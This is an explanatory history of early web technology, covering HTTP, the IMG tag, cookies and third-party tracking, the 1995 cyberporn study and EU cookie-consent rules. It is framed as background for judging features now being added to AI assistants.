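# From text-only pages to tracking, advertising and ranking: what the history of the web suggests for judging AI interfaces

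## How a web page reaches the screen, and the text-only web of 1990 to 1993

The World Wide Web is a system of linked documents that people read over the internet. Tim Berners-Lee, a British computer scientist, proposed it in 1989 at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and had a working prototype by the end of 1990. Nearly all of it was text for the first few years. Between 1993 and 1998 developers added pictures inside the page, cookies (short texts that let a site recognise a returning browser), invisible images that reveal who has viewed a page, advertisements that open in their own windows, and a search engine, Google, that ranks pages by the links pointing to them. Each addition solved a real problem but later gave people reason to complain of lost privacy, nuisance or deception.

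Companies that make AI assistants, which use language models to answer questions or act for a user in conversation, are now adding counterparts to several of these features, including memory of past conversations and advertising. Judging these assistants by the web's history requires knowing fairly precisely how the older features worked, and all of them depend on how a browser fetches a page.

### One page load

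A browser is a program that fetches and displays web pages. A server is a computer that stores pages or images and sends them on request. The two communicate under the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), a set of rules for what each side may send and in what order. Berners-Lee (1993), in *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP)*, divided every exchange into four stages: connection, request, response and close.

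Suppose a reader has a library's index page open and selects a link to http://library.example/maps/dorset.html. The first part of that address names the protocol, the middle part names the server, and the rest names one document on it. The browser looks up the server's numeric network address in the internet's directory of names and opens a connection. Then it sends a request, a message that asks for one page, image or other file. In the style of 1993 the request might look like this:

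```
GET /maps/dorset.html HTTP/1.0
Accept: text/html
User-Agent: LII-Cello/1.0 libwww/2.5
Referer: http://library.example/index.html
```

The first line contains the command, the document's name and the protocol version. The labelled lines below it are headers, which the server may use or ignore. Here they list the formats the browser can handle, the browser's name, and the page that contained the link.

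The server's response has a similar structure. It opens with a status code, such as 200 for success or 404 for a document the server can't find. Headers follow, with details such as the document's format and the date it was last changed. The document itself comes last, usually in HTML (Hypertext Markup Language), which is ordinary text with tags that mark headings, paragraphs and links. The browser uses the tags to lay out the page, and the connection closes. Later versions of HTTP keep the connection open for several requests, but the basic pattern remains the same.

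### What the server learns

Even this small exchange leaves the server's owner with some knowledge of the reader. The 1993 draft gave mostly housekeeping reasons for it.

| Information | How it reaches the server | What the designers wanted it for |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | With the connection itself, since the server must know where to send its reply | Logs, and checks on whether a reader belongs to an organisation |
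| Browser type | User-Agent header | Statistics, and tracing software that breaks the rules |
| Page the reader came from | Referer header (the misspelling stuck) | Lists of pages that link to a document, and repair of bad links |
| Reader's email address | From header, if the browser sends one | Logs, and a weak form of access control |

A browser can leave out any of the headers, but it can't hide the network address from the computer it connects to. Davis (1992), in *can an HTTP server determine identity of client?*, asked how a server at Cornell University could give people inside the university more access than people outside it, because some of its databases were restricted to the campus. HTTP had no feature for this. Berners-Lee (1992) replied under the same title that the server did know the network address, which was more reliable than anything the reader's software might insert.

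An address is a reliable guide to a machine but reveals little about the person using it. Everyone in an office may appear under one address, and someone dialling in from home may get a new one every time. Addresses were good enough for Cornell's purpose but quite poor for following an individual.

The Referer line had a harmless stated purpose, which was to help server owners find broken links by giving them the address of the page with the link on it. It also let them see which page the reader had open a moment before.

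### Why the protocol keeps no memory

HTTP is stateless, meaning the server treats every request as though it were the first. In the original 1991 version, which Stanford's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP)* reproduces in part, a request consisted of the word GET and an address. The browser sent no information about the reader, and the server did not need to store anything about the request after the connection closed.

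In *The world-wide web*, Berners-Lee, Cailliau and Groff (1992) explained that they deliberately avoided lasting sessions with a server because readers would jump quickly along links to documents on other servers. They also wanted to exchange as few messages as possible, because they expected long-distance delays to become the main thing slowing a page down. The 1993 draft aimed for about a tenth of a second per jump.

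This arrangement works well for a library of documents, because fetching one doesn't require remembering what the same reader requested before. In the same reply to Davis, Berners-Lee set out a second principle that supported it, that an address should give the same document, or an error, to everyone who requests it. Otherwise, there would be little use in giving a colleague an address. He therefore advised Davis to label private material and refuse unauthorized requests for it, rather than quietly remove links that some readers had no right to follow. A page designed to change for each visitor breaks this rule.

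Statelessness is a problem for online shops. If a customer puts one book in a basket, then moves to another page and adds a second, the server cannot link the two requests. Cookies were introduced in 1994 to solve this.

### Browsing before Mosaic

Several browsers came before Mosaic, which brought the web to a wide public in 1993. The first, Berners-Lee's WorldWideWeb, ran only on NeXT workstations, which were expensive and uncommon. Most people at CERN had much simpler equipment on their desks, so *Information Management* (Berners-Lee, 1989), the original proposal for the web, had called for plain text on screens of 24 lines by 80 characters and classed graphics as "an optional extra".

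The line-mode browser met that need. According to CERN's *History to date*, Nicola Pellow started work on it in November 1990, it was released generally on CERN's central machines in May 1991, and anyone could download it over the internet from January 1992. It ran on many kinds of computer and displayed only text. CERN's *Line Mode Browser 2013* (2013) explains that readers could not click links with a mouse and had to type everything. To follow a link, they typed its number. FUNET's *The Line Mode www Browser* attributes this design to the many incompatible terminals still in use.

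Lynx, a text browser from the University of Kansas, was more comfortable because it filled the whole screen and let the reader move around in it. According to the Lynx project, early versions used their own hypertext format. Montulli (1993), in *Lynx 2.0 Alpha with WWW support*, announced on 11 March 1993 that Lynx was now a complete web browser. This was some weeks after the first test release of Mosaic, so text and graphical browsing grew side by side for a while.

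The pages were plain. CERN's *HTML Tags*, an early list of HTML elements, covers titles, headings, paragraphs, lists, glossaries, addresses and links, but has no tag for a picture. The History of the Web's *The Origin of the IMG Tag* puts the number of elements at around 18 by early 1993. An author who wanted to show a photograph or a graph could link to the image file, which opened in a separate window when a reader with a suitable computer clicked the link. The line-mode browser couldn't open it.

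The web of 1990 to 1993 had no advertisements and nobody tracked its readers, but it was small and of little use to most people. CERN's *Web History* lists what scientists could look up there in early 1992: phone numbers, email addresses, news groups, and documentation for computers and software. Most servers were at academic sites that worked with CERN. The web was still tiny in late 1993, when it had over 500 known servers and about 1% of internet traffic, according to CERN's *A short history of the Web*. MacManus's *1993*, an instalment of a history of web design, counts about 620 servers at the end of that year. The absence of tracking and advertising was partly due to the web's design, but also to its small, mostly academic audience, which gave little reason for either.

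### What this web could not do

A server could not recognise a returning reader, but the designers were already sketching ways round this. W3C's *HyperText Request* (1992), a design note from that September, describes a request that carries a profile of the reader. The example profile includes a user name, a password, an email address and an employer. The server could store the profile and send back a short key for the reader to use in its place on later visits. A comment in the note suggests keeping such keys in the user's own account to save connection time. The scheme was close to the cookie, which appeared two years later, but it never came into general use.

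In January 1993 Dave Raggett of Hewlett-Packard proposed that every request should include the reader's email address and preferably their full name. Berners-Lee (1993), in *Re: HTTP2: Authentication*, agreed that administrators needed to identify people, but hesitated over privacy. His rule of thumb was that a server might record who had been reading and what had been read, "but not who read what". The protocol didn't enforce this rule, which was a custom among people who mostly knew one another. The November 1993 draft of the protocol still had a From header, with logging as one of its uses.

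The early web also had no working way to charge for documents. Berners-Lee's 1993 draft included a Cost header for a document's price, a ChargeTo header for the reader's account, and a status code, 402, meaning that payment was required. He recommended that the reader's side state the most it would pay. The draft left the format of these features "to be specified", and no charging scheme existed to define it.

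In 1992 the web's protocol had no way to keep a shopping basket or take payment, and part of the network also restricted commerce. The US National Science Foundation ran a backbone, a long-distance network that linked universities and research centres. Partan (1992) circulated the backbone's new terms of use in *Re: access to and acceptable use of NREN networks*. The terms limited it to research and education. Firms could announce new products for researchers but could not advertise, and most profit-making activity was banned, including selling tickets to sports events. These terms applied only to the backbone, and the networks connected to it could set their own.

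The last limit matters most for privacy. A text browser contacted only the servers its reader chose, such as by typing an address or picking a link, and a page of text gave it no reason to fetch anything else. Redirection was a partial exception. Under the 1993 draft, a server could answer that a document had moved, and the browser would normally go to the new address by itself.

### First party and third party

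That changed when Mosaic's developers introduced a tag, IMG, that places a picture inside the page. The tag holds the picture's address, the browser fetches the picture without waiting for a click, and the address can point to any server in the world. Take a news page with an image from an advertising company:

```
Reader opens news.example/today.html

Browser --- request 1: the page -----> news.example   FIRST PARTY
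Browser <-- text, plus "image here:
            ads.example/banner.gif" --- news.example

Browser --- request 2: the image ----> ads.example    THIRD PARTY
            Referer: news.example/today.html
Browser <-- the image ---------------- ads.example
```

The first party is the site the user chose to visit, and a third party is any other site whose content that page makes the browser fetch. The terms describe a site's role in a visit, without implying that the site is good or bad. The advertising company becomes the first party if someone visits its own site, and many third parties supply only something harmless, such as a map or a typeface.

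The second request works like the first, so the advertising company receives the reader's network address, the browser type and, under the 1993 rules, the address of the article. The reader did not ask to contact the company, and the only visible sign of the contact is a picture. If the company supplies images to a hundred other sites, requests from all of them arrive in the same log.

The 1993 draft also described another way to deliver pictures, in which the server packs a document and its images into a single message. If that had become the usual method, the news site could have sent the advertisement itself, and the advertising company's server would have received nothing from the reader. Page authors could presumably still have pointed to images on other servers, so the method would have made such requests less common but not prevented them.

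Three problems recur in the features that developers built on this foundation. The first is privacy: companies collect records of what people read and do, often without their knowledge. The second is annoyance: sites take up attention, time and screen space that users never offered. The third is manipulation: people with something to gain influence what users see, by paying for placement or gaming the software that chooses, while the result still looks like impartial information.

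## Images inside the page: the IMG tag of 1993

Marc Andreessen, a programmer at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, helped to write the browser Mosaic and wanted it to show pictures in the middle of the text. On 25 February 1993 he proposed this on www-talk, the mailing list where the web's developers debated technical changes. His message, *proposed new tag* (Andreessen, 1993), described an optional HTML tag, IMG, that required only the address of an image file. The browser would "attempt to pull over the network" the file and draw it where the tag stood. If an author put the tag inside a link, the picture became a button. His group already had this working in Mosaic, and he asked for better ideas.

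### Sixteen days on a mailing list

Several arrived within a day. Tony Johnson of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, a physics laboratory in California, had built almost the same tag into his own browser, Midas, under the name ICON. His version let the page's author give a picture's name as well as its address. If the browser had a picture of that name built in, it would draw that copy instead of fetching one.

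Berners-Lee replied on 26 February that he "hadn't wanted a special tag". He would have made a picture an ordinary link with two labels: EMBED for a file that belongs inside the page, and PRESENT for a file that opens whenever the page does. For a map of Dorset, the two designs would look roughly like this:

```
Andreessen:   <IMG SRC="http://maps.example/dorset.gif">

Berners-Lee:  <A HREF="http://maps.example/dorset.gif"
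                 REL="EMBED, PRESENT">Map of Dorset</A>
```

Jim Davis, the Cornell developer who had asked about identifying readers the year before, asked whether PRESENT meant that the link counted as clicked, and Berners-Lee said it did. Berners-Lee preferred links partly because older browsers would ignore the labels but still show a working link. He also thought that the reader, rather than the author, might want to choose which figures appeared in the page and whether related files opened automatically.

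He seems to have had convenience in mind. A browser that followed every PRESENT label would have contacted other servers just as readily as one that followed IMG. Still, his version let readers turn automatic loading on or off.

Berners-Lee also did not want to change HTML until "it has gone to RFC track", the process by which internet engineers publish their standards. Andreessen replied a few hours later that he agreed, but that some browsers would add pictures "even if it's not standard", so their developers should settle on one form from the start. He had a point, since Midas had its own picture tag and Pei Wei said that his browser, Viola, had several, though he kept them out of HTML and thought the language should stay stable for now. Andreessen was also about to add pictures to his own browser.

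Jay Weber of Enterprise Integration Technologies disliked adding a tag for one medium at a time, because somebody would soon want another for audio. As a compromise, Berners-Lee proposed on 2 March that the tag be renamed INCLUDE or EMBED and allowed to refer to any type of document.

Andreessen turned this down on 12 March, when version 0.10 of Mosaic was nearly ready for release. Embedding whole documents raised "nasty issues", he wrote, such as a page that embeds a second page that embeds the first. Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, pointed out that a browser could catch such loops by keeping track of the pages it was already embedding. Andreessen then gave a better reason. A page assembled from many files could become arbitrarily complex and slow, he wrote, and it would abandon the web's "single-hop principle", by which one click fetched one document. He admitted that IMG also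 broke the principle, though "in a very limited sense".

IMG won because it was small, it worked, and Mosaic was about to bring it to a large audience. According to O'Reilly's *A Long Digression into How Standards Are Made*, an annotated history of the exchange, nobody implemented the INCLUDE tag, but some later tags resemble it. One of these is iframe, which places an entire page, often from another site, inside the page the reader opened. HTML eventually got audio and video tags, much as Weber had feared.

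### Requests without clicks

The IMG tag could load a picture from any server on the web. An author at one university could include the address of a weather map at another, and each reader's browser would automatically fetch the current map from the second university's server. The author didn't have to copy the file or keep it up to date.

The developers already had an alternative. Three months earlier, Raggett (1992) had suggested in *Pictures & HTML* that the server holding the page should send the pictures with it, to avoid the delay of another trip across the network. A correspondent at the University of Waterloo in Canada had tried something similar and found it efficient only when each picture came in a single format, but different screens needed different formats. Raggett thought the browser could list the formats it could display and the server could then choose. His proposal is close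 to the one-message delivery in Berners-Lee's 1993 draft.

In eighteen archived messages from the IMG discussion, the developers discussed names, file formats, loops and speed. No message mentioned privacy or what the owner of the image's server would learn. The omission is understandable on a small academic network with no advertisers, but the design allowed tracking whether or not anyone had planned it.

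A tracking image can be too small to see. In February 1998, someone posted to cypherpunks, a mailing list for programmers concerned with privacy, under the subject line "I was auto-outed by an IMG tag in HTML spam". The same kind of tracking works today in any software that loads images from addresses other people supply, including chatbots that show images in their answers.

The early complaints were about network load. Netscape, the browser that Andreessen's new company had just produced, fetched all of a page's pictures at once, so site owners saw four or five entries appear together in their logs for a single reader. In an argument about this on www-talk, Lentz (1994) replied that the problem had existed "ever since people started playing with whimsical inlined images". *Mosaic Will Kill My Network!*, a study of traffic at the chip maker Intel, began from network administrators' fear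 that multimedia files would overload their systems. Faster lines and better caching could relieve the load, but the added capacity did not solve the problem of who received the requests.

### The security hole of August 1993

Within six months, VanHeyningen (1993) had noticed that pages could now make browsers do things without their users' knowledge. His *WWW Security Hole* told www-talk about a demonstration page he had put up at Indiana University. It exploited Gopher, an older system for browsing files through menus, which Mosaic could also read. A Gopher address can contain text for the browser to send to the server. Mail servers take commands as lines of text, so an author could write mail commands into a Gopher address and point it at a mail server. Anyone who opened the page in Mosaic sent a harmless email to the administrator of their own machine.

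VanHeyningen had chosen to make his version harmless, but he explained that he could probably alter some popular page so that several thousand people would unknowingly send threatening mail that could be traced to them. Tony Sanders of Berkeley Software Design doubted that anyone would be punished for this, since an investigator could search the file where Mosaic kept a history of visited addresses. He thought the larger problem was that the browser fetched images "behind the users back", whereas a user could at least read the address of a normal link before clicking on it. The next day William Fenner of the US Naval Research Laboratory tried the experiment. The dangerous page appeared in his history file, but the request it had triggered did not, because Mosaic did not record image fetches there.

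People on the list disagreed about whose fault this was. Andreessen blamed the mail protocol, which he considered beyond repair. Robert Raisch argued that the web's developers had no duty to restrict a useful tool just because other people's services were badly built. VanHeyningen replied that "safety is more important than functionality", and compared his proposed fix to a speed limit. He wanted a modest change in which browsers would stop passing line breaks to Gopher servers and would refuse Gopher addresses that pointed at ports other standard services used.

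This warning was about forged actions, and reading it as a forecast of tracking would be a stretch. But forged actions and tracking are both possible because a page's author decides what the reader's browser will request. Sanders came nearest to a general remedy when he suggested that browsers might let cautious users approve unusual requests. By October the list had taken a narrower view. Charles Henrich of Michigan State University, summing up an earlier discussion of delaying pictures, wrote that the user and the browser should decide whether pictures loaded, and that the choice did not belong in the HTML. Readers kept the choice Berners-Lee had wanted to offer, but it became a setting, and the default was to load everything.

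### Pornography and a misread number

Public alarm about pictures on the internet focused on pornography. On 3 July 1995, Time ran a cover story on "cyberporn", with a wide-eyed child at a keyboard on the front. The story relied on a Georgetown Law Journal study by Martin Rimm, an electrical engineering undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. The study's best-known figure was that 83.5% of pictures in certain parts of the internet were pornographic.

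Most of Rimm's material came from adult bulletin boards, not the internet. These were privately run computers that customers dialled by telephone and paid to use. He collected 917,410 file listings from them. A program sorted the descriptions by their wording, and his team examined about 10,000 of the images to check the sorting. He used the boards' download counts to work out what customers preferred.

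The 83.5% figure came from a smaller part of the study, which covered Usenet, a worldwide set of discussion groups that people used mainly for text. McCullagh's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes* reports how Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, two management professors at Vanderbilt University, traced the calculation. Rimm took 32 newsgroups that carried picture files, classed 17 of them as pornographic, and counted 4,206 image posts in those 17. That was 83.5% of the total, which implies only about 5,000 posts overall. The table lists the figure with others from the same study.

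| What the figure covers | Pornographic share |
|---|---|
| Posts in 32 Usenet groups for picture files | 83.5% |
| All Usenet messages | about 3% |
| Traffic on the main US internet backbone, by volume | about 2.5% |
| Websites with R- or X-rated images | 9 of 11,576 |

The headline figure therefore describes a few newsgroups, more than half of which Rimm had picked out as pornographic. It does not apply to the web, where his own count came to fewer than one site in a thousand. Rosenberg (1995) noted in *Talking Back to Time* that Time left out the web count, even though the web was the easiest part of the internet to use and presumably the part that worried parents. IMG made pictures appear on a web page immediately, whereas a Usenet picture arrived as lines of scrambled characters that the reader had to decode.

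Several critics also made a mistake when they multiplied the 3% by Usenet's 11.5% share of internet traffic and concluded that pornographic pictures made up less than half of one percent of traffic. The 3% is a share of messages, and a picture takes up far more data than a paragraph of text. The pornographic groups accounted for 22% of Usenet by volume, or about 2.5% of internet traffic. Rosenberg found Rimm's case for the higher number persuasive but still called it "a pretty modest number".

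Hoffman and Novak posted their critique on the web within days, and Routledge later reprinted it as *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws* (2003). They objected that Rimm had analysed descriptions of pictures on selected American boards, and that his findings did not extend to "online" in general. They also disputed his claim that sexual images were perhaps the largest recreational use of computer networks, because he had counted Usenet postings, which do not show who downloads or reads them. Godwin, a lawyer for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, similarly objected to generalising from 68 adult boards.

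Better checking might have caught all this. According to *Cyberporn study*, an article in Columbia University's magazine 21stC, the law journal did not use peer review, and its agreement with Rimm and Time kept others from reading the study before publication. Hoffman had told Time that she doubted the methods, but the cover story did not mention her doubts. According to the Associated Press's *Internet Porn Survey Debated* (1995), the writer, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, later told reporters that he regretted the omission. He had also cut a clumsy sentence distinguishing the bulletin boards from the internet, because he had to lose 50 lines. In hindsight he wished for "a real big fat paragraph high up".

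By then Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa had combined the two parts of the study into one wrong claim. He told the Senate that 83.5% of 900,000 images on the internet were pornographic. He was backing a bill to make it a crime to knowingly transmit sexually explicit material to minors. Grassley dropped Rimm from the witness list for a hearing after news came of a formal inquiry into whether Rimm and his advisers had broken academic rules. The confusion continued after the correction, and even the critical article in 21stC wrongly traced the 83.5% figure to the bulletin boards.

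### From the Communications Decency Act to age checks

The Senate attached internet rules to a telecommunications bill in June 1995, shortly before Time's story appeared, so the study did not prompt the legislation, but the story gave supporters a number to quote. Congress passed the final version in February 1996 as the Communications Decency Act, which made it a crime to send indecent material to anyone under 18 over the internet, or to display "patently offensive" material where minors could see it.

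The American Civil Liberties Union sued, and a federal court in Philadelphia blocked the indecency rules in 1996. The Supreme Court affirmed the decision the next year in *Reno v. ACLU* because the rules suppressed a great deal of speech that adults were entitled to exchange. But the ban on obscene material remained in force, as did a section that protects websites from liability for much of what their users post.

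Congress tried again in 1998 with a narrower law, which covered commercial web publishers and material "harmful to minors". In *Declaration of Expert Witness Donna Hoffman*, Hoffman argued against it in the same Philadelphia court. She noted that many sites that charged readers nothing still existed to make money, so the word "commercial" did not narrow the law much. Explicit pictures also appeared on foreign and amateur sites. She thought people were unlikely to come across such material without looking for it. The courts blocked this law too, and it never took effect.

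Alfred Aho, who chaired Columbia's computer science department, had explained in the 21stC article that a government could regulate material at its source, in transit, or where it arrives. He thought the only workable option was for parents to block material at the receiving end, because controls at the source conflicted with the First Amendment and nobody could inspect every message in transit. He added that an American law could bind only users in the United States.

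Filtering at the receiving end is still common, and American schools and libraries that accept certain federal internet subsidies have to use it. But lawmakers have returned to regulating the websites themselves, with more success than in the 1990s. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes a website verify its visitors' ages if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Britain has required strong age checks on sites that carry pornography since July 2025. These checks revive the privacy problem and make it worse, because an adult may have to show an identity document or submit to a face scan before reading a page. Texas forbids sites to keep the identifying information, but visitors have to trust the site, or the company that does the checking, to obey. A retained record would connect a named person to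 what they read.

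## Cookies: from shopping baskets to tracking across sites

Cookies let websites recognise returning visitors long before any law made sites ask for an identity document. A cookie is data that a browser stores for a server and sends back with later requests. Lou Montulli, who had worked on the text browser Lynx before joining Netscape, designed the cookie in 1994 because the company wanted to support shopping baskets. The first public test version of Netscape's browser, released that September, already included cookies, though few people knew.

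Montulli and his colleagues distrusted governments and did not want anyone to be able to follow people around the web. Montulli opposed giving each browser a permanent number to show to every site, though that would have been a simple way to recognise visitors. Browsers sent a cookie back only to the site that had set it, so a shop could recognise its own customers without learning where else they went.

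### A shopping basket in headers

Suppose a customer of an online bookshop wants an atlas and a dictionary. With the less important headers left out, the browser and the server exchange something like this:

```
1  Browser -> shop.example     GET /atlas.html

2  shop.example -> browser     200 OK
                               Set-Cookie: basket=7f3a; path=/
                               (the page about the atlas)

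3  Browser -> shop.example     POST /add   (item: atlas)
                               Cookie: basket=7f3a

4  Browser -> shop.example     POST /add   (item: dictionary)
                               Cookie: basket=7f3a
```

The Set-Cookie line is a request for the browser to store a name and a value, here "basket" and "7f3a". The browser then copies them into a Cookie line each time it contacts the same server. The server still handles message 4 as a fresh request, but it can look up 7f3a in its records, find the basket with the atlas in it, and add the dictionary.

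A shop can also keep the order itself in the cookies. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Kristol and Montulli, 1997), the first formal standard for cookies, uses an order by the cartoon character Wile E. Coyote as an example. He logs in, picks a rocket launcher and chooses FedEx, and the server sets a cookie after each step. His last request carries all three cookies, so the server can process the order from that message alone.

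Before cookies, some online shops stored the basket in the addresses of their pages or in hidden parts of forms. A customer who pressed the Back button then got an older basket, and anyone with a little skill could edit the address and send the shop an altered order.

A Set-Cookie line can carry further instructions. The path limits a cookie to one part of a site, and a "secure" flag limits it to encrypted connections. An expiry date tells the browser how long to keep the cookie. If there is no date, the browser should discard the cookie at the end of the session, so it lasts long enough for buying books. If the date is years ahead, the site can recognise the same computer years later.

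The last instruction, the domain, gave the standard's writers the most technical trouble. Big shops run several servers, so a server at shop.books.com may set a cookie for all of books.com, and the browser will then send it to pay.books.com as well. To stop a server from setting a cookie for all of .com, Netscape counted dots. A domain with one of seven endings, such as .com or .edu, needed at least two dots (.books.com), and any other domain needed three. But an address does not show who controls it. Departments of one firm may reasonably share cookies, but shops in an online mall, at shop1.mall.com and shop2.mall.com, should not see each other's.

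### One advertising server, three sites

Tracking across sites requires only cookies and the IMG tag. For example, a health site, a job site and a newspaper might each sell space to the same advertising company and include an image from its server, ads.example, on their pages.

On Monday a reader opens the health site's page about diabetes. The browser has no cookie for ads.example yet, so that server sends its picture with the line "Set-Cookie: id=48213" and an expiry date several years away. On Wednesday the same reader looks at night-shift vacancies on the job site. That page also contains an image from ads.example, so the browser asks for it and attaches the cookie it received on Monday. On Friday the same happens at the newspaper. The advertising company's log now contains these entries:

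| Day | Cookie in the request | Referer header (page with the image on it) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | None, so the server issues 48213 | clinic.example/diabetes.html |
| Wednesday | 48213 | jobs.example/night-shifts.html |
| Friday | 48213 | news.example/personal-bankruptcy.html |

The operators of the three sites may not know of one another, and none of them has this list. The browser followed Montulli's rule, sending the ads.example cookie only to ads.example. The rule depended on people choosing the servers they deal with, and the IMG tag had made that untrue. Montulli has since admitted that he missed this.

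With the list, the company can limit how often reader 48213 sees the same advertisement, guess at the reader's interests, or sell the profile. The number is not a name, as advertising companies stressed, but Kristol and Montulli warned in the standard that a visitor's identity may come out later, when the visitor fills in a form. If the job site passes on the name from an application, the advertising company can also attach it to Monday's page about diabetes. In 2000 DoubleClick, the best-known advertising network, faced a federal investigation over a plan of this kind.

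A shop can also build a profile with its own cookies, but it covers only the shop's pages, which the customer chose to visit.

### The standard of 1997

In April 1995, developers on the www-talk mailing list began discussing how a server might follow a visitor from page to page. Brian Behlendorf suggested that the browser generate its own session number, change it at each restart, and let the user control it. David Kristol of Bell Labs proposed a short text that the server would choose and the browser would return only to that server, with advice to discard it when the browser closed. Montulli proposed Netscape's cookie.

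The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body whose volunteers write the internet's technical standards, had a working group on HTTP. In December 1995 the group's co-chair asked the rival proposers to agree on one method. Kristol led a subgroup to do this, which grew to eight people, including Montulli. They soon chose Netscape's cookie because many browsers already had it, and set out to make its rather loose description more precise.

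In February 1996 the subgroup identified third-party cookies, like the one from ads.example, as a serious threat to privacy. Koen Holtman, a Dutch member, raised the problem after working out for himself how a company could use them to build profiles. He persuaded the others that Europeans at least would object. The European Union had adopted a directive four months earlier that called for informed consent before anyone collected personal data. The members were hardly thinking of advertisers. DoubleClick had incorporated only that January, and they first mentioned it in their discussions in June.

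The group based its remedy on whether users can see where a request will go before the browser sends it. They usually can with links, but not with images that load automatically, as Tony Sanders had pointed out on www-talk in 1993. RFC 2109, the standard published in February 1997, therefore barred browsers from accepting or sending cookies when a request that users couldn't check in this way went to an unrelated site. Browser makers could offer a setting to lift the ban, as long as it was off by default. Browsers also had to let users refuse all cookies, and if a browser asked when closing whether to keep any, the default answer had to be no.

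Objections started before publication. In August 1996 Paul Grand told the IETF's steering group that the rule would hurt web commerce, because sites needed outside companies for advertising and other services. Harald Alvestrand, a member of the steering group, replied that he did not see how being unable to follow users would hurt those services much. If anything, the steering group thought the draft was too lenient. The draft had treated reading a page's HTML source as a way to check where requests would go, but the group doubted that most people could do this.

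The main argument came after February 1997, when the press began covering cookies. Dwight Merriman of DoubleClick wrote in March that an "off" default was practically a ban, since "99% of the population will see no reason to change the default". Yaron Goland of Microsoft worried about small sites that depended on advertising, and thought the web would become less varied without them. Others replied that the rule still allowed advertising. A network could send an advertisement with every page and choose it by the page's subject, but could no longer choose it by what the reader had looked at on other sites, which was the kind of targeting that paid best.

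Benjamin Franz had raised a better objection the previous summer, in an exchange about sharing cookies between servers. He pointed out that sites had many covert ways to pass such information around. If the standard blocked the open way, he argued, sites would use methods that were harder to detect, and users would feel safe when they weren't. Holtman wrote in 1997 that the standard was not presented as making the web more private, only as removing behaviour that went against what users expected.

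Dan Jaye offered a compromise called certified cookies. Each cookie would arrive with a signed certificate stating how the sender would use the information, and independent agencies would audit the senders. Users would set their preferences once, and the browser would then accept or refuse each cookie without asking. The working group liked the idea as an addition to the ban, while some advertisers saw it as a way to get around the ban. That May, the web consortium W3C began P3P, a related project for machine-readable privacy policies.

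The standard also had a fault unrelated to privacy. It added new attributes to the Set-Cookie line. Netscape's browser took the first item on the line as the cookie, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer took the last one it did not recognise. In Holtman's test, Internet Explorer discarded the cookie and sent back "Max-Age=15552000", the attribute giving the cookie's lifetime in seconds. The group eventually moved the new attributes to a separate header, Set-Cookie2. A site that adopted it had to send both headers to new visitors for years and gained almost nothing.

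By August 1997 participants were repeating the same arguments. Kristol took the privacy rules out, got agreement on the technical text, and restored the rules in February 1998. To his surprise, nobody commented. The document then made no progress for two years, apparently because the steering group wanted guidelines on the proper use of cookies to go with it. It came out in October 2000 as RFC 2965, with the third-party rule intact. Netscape and Microsoft largely ignored it, and both left third-party cookies on.

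### Why the default stayed on

Montulli has written that in 1996 he alone decided that Netscape's browser would not block third-party cookies by default, though Netscape did add a setting to refuse them. Soon afterwards, his name appeared on the standard that required browser makers to block them.

Kristol later gave several reasons for the failure, including delay. The text was essentially finished after seven months, and the IETF took another seven to publish it. In those fourteen months Internet Explorer grew from almost nothing into a serious competitor, online shops invested in software that used the old cookies, and advertising networks built businesses on third-party cookies. The delay explains a good deal of the failure, because an "off" default would have met almost no organised opposition in early 1996. But it explains less about Netscape, which had Montulli in the group from the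 start and could have changed the setting at any time, even without a published standard.

Kristol also thought that browser makers listened to those who paid them. In his account, Netscape and Microsoft gave browsers away to win users and sold server software to companies, which wanted targeted advertising. That seems right about Microsoft but fits Netscape less well. Montulli recalls that many businesses paid for Netscape's browser and that the company came to depend on this income until Microsoft's free browser ended it. Even so, the buyers were businesses, and individual readers paid little.

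His third reason was that important companies were missing from the discussions. Microsoft did not take part until about the time the standard appeared. The advertising networks did not know that the IETF was writing a rule about their main tool, although anyone could have joined the mailing list, and Kristol wondered whether his group should have told them. Their presence might have produced certified cookies sooner, but it is hard to see why it would have made them accept the default.

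Advertisers argued that their profiles were anonymous, that people would rather see advertisements that interested them, and that free sites needed the income. They also thought that asking permission for each cookie would be too burdensome, and the many consent banners people have seen since give that objection some support. The claim about anonymity held up least well, because of DoubleClick.

In 2001 WebSideStory, a company that measured web traffic, reported that users had rejected fewer than 1% of cookies in over a billion page views. The low rate has several possible explanations, though an advertiser could take it as proof that people don't mind cookies. Kristol suggested that people might not know that cookies exist or that companies use them for tracking. They might also have found the controls too crude and given up, since refusing all cookies broke most online shops and asking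 for a warning each time made some sites unusable. Or they might have trusted companies, or the law, to prevent abuse.

The figure doesn't show which of these is true. It covers every kind of cookie, including those that keep people logged in, and nearly all browsers accepted cookies by default. It fits Merriman's 99% very well. If browsers had refused third-party cookies from the beginning, presumably about as few people would have changed the setting to allow them, and privacy campaigners could have cited that number instead.

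### European consent law and its banners

The European Union's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 required sites to tell visitors about cookies and let them refuse. A 2009 amendment changed the default by requiring consent beforehand, except for cookies that a service strictly needs, such as one for a shopping basket. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, tightened the definition of consent, and in 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

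The law required users' consent for tracking cookies, but browsers did not change, and the most popular one accepted all cookies by default. Each site therefore had to ask for consent itself, usually with a banner. The site designs the banner and profits when users accept. France's data protection authority requires that refusing be as simple as accepting, but many banners have an "accept" button and hide the option to refuse in a menu. Some let people refuse only if they buy a subscription.

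For *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026) sent an automated browser from a European address to the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. The browser searched in five languages for buttons to accept or refuse cookies, and could go through menus to find a way to refuse. It accepted cookies on about 44% of the sites it reached and refused them on about 28%.

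Part of that gap comes from design, though the low figures overall mostly reflect sites without any banner. The researchers checked 50 sites where the program had failed to refuse. Twenty-three had no banner, six had a set of switches instead of a refuse button, two offered no way to refuse, and one charged for refusing. Most of the others were dead sites or in a language the program did not support. A person could have used the switches, although someone who wants to read an article may well not bother.

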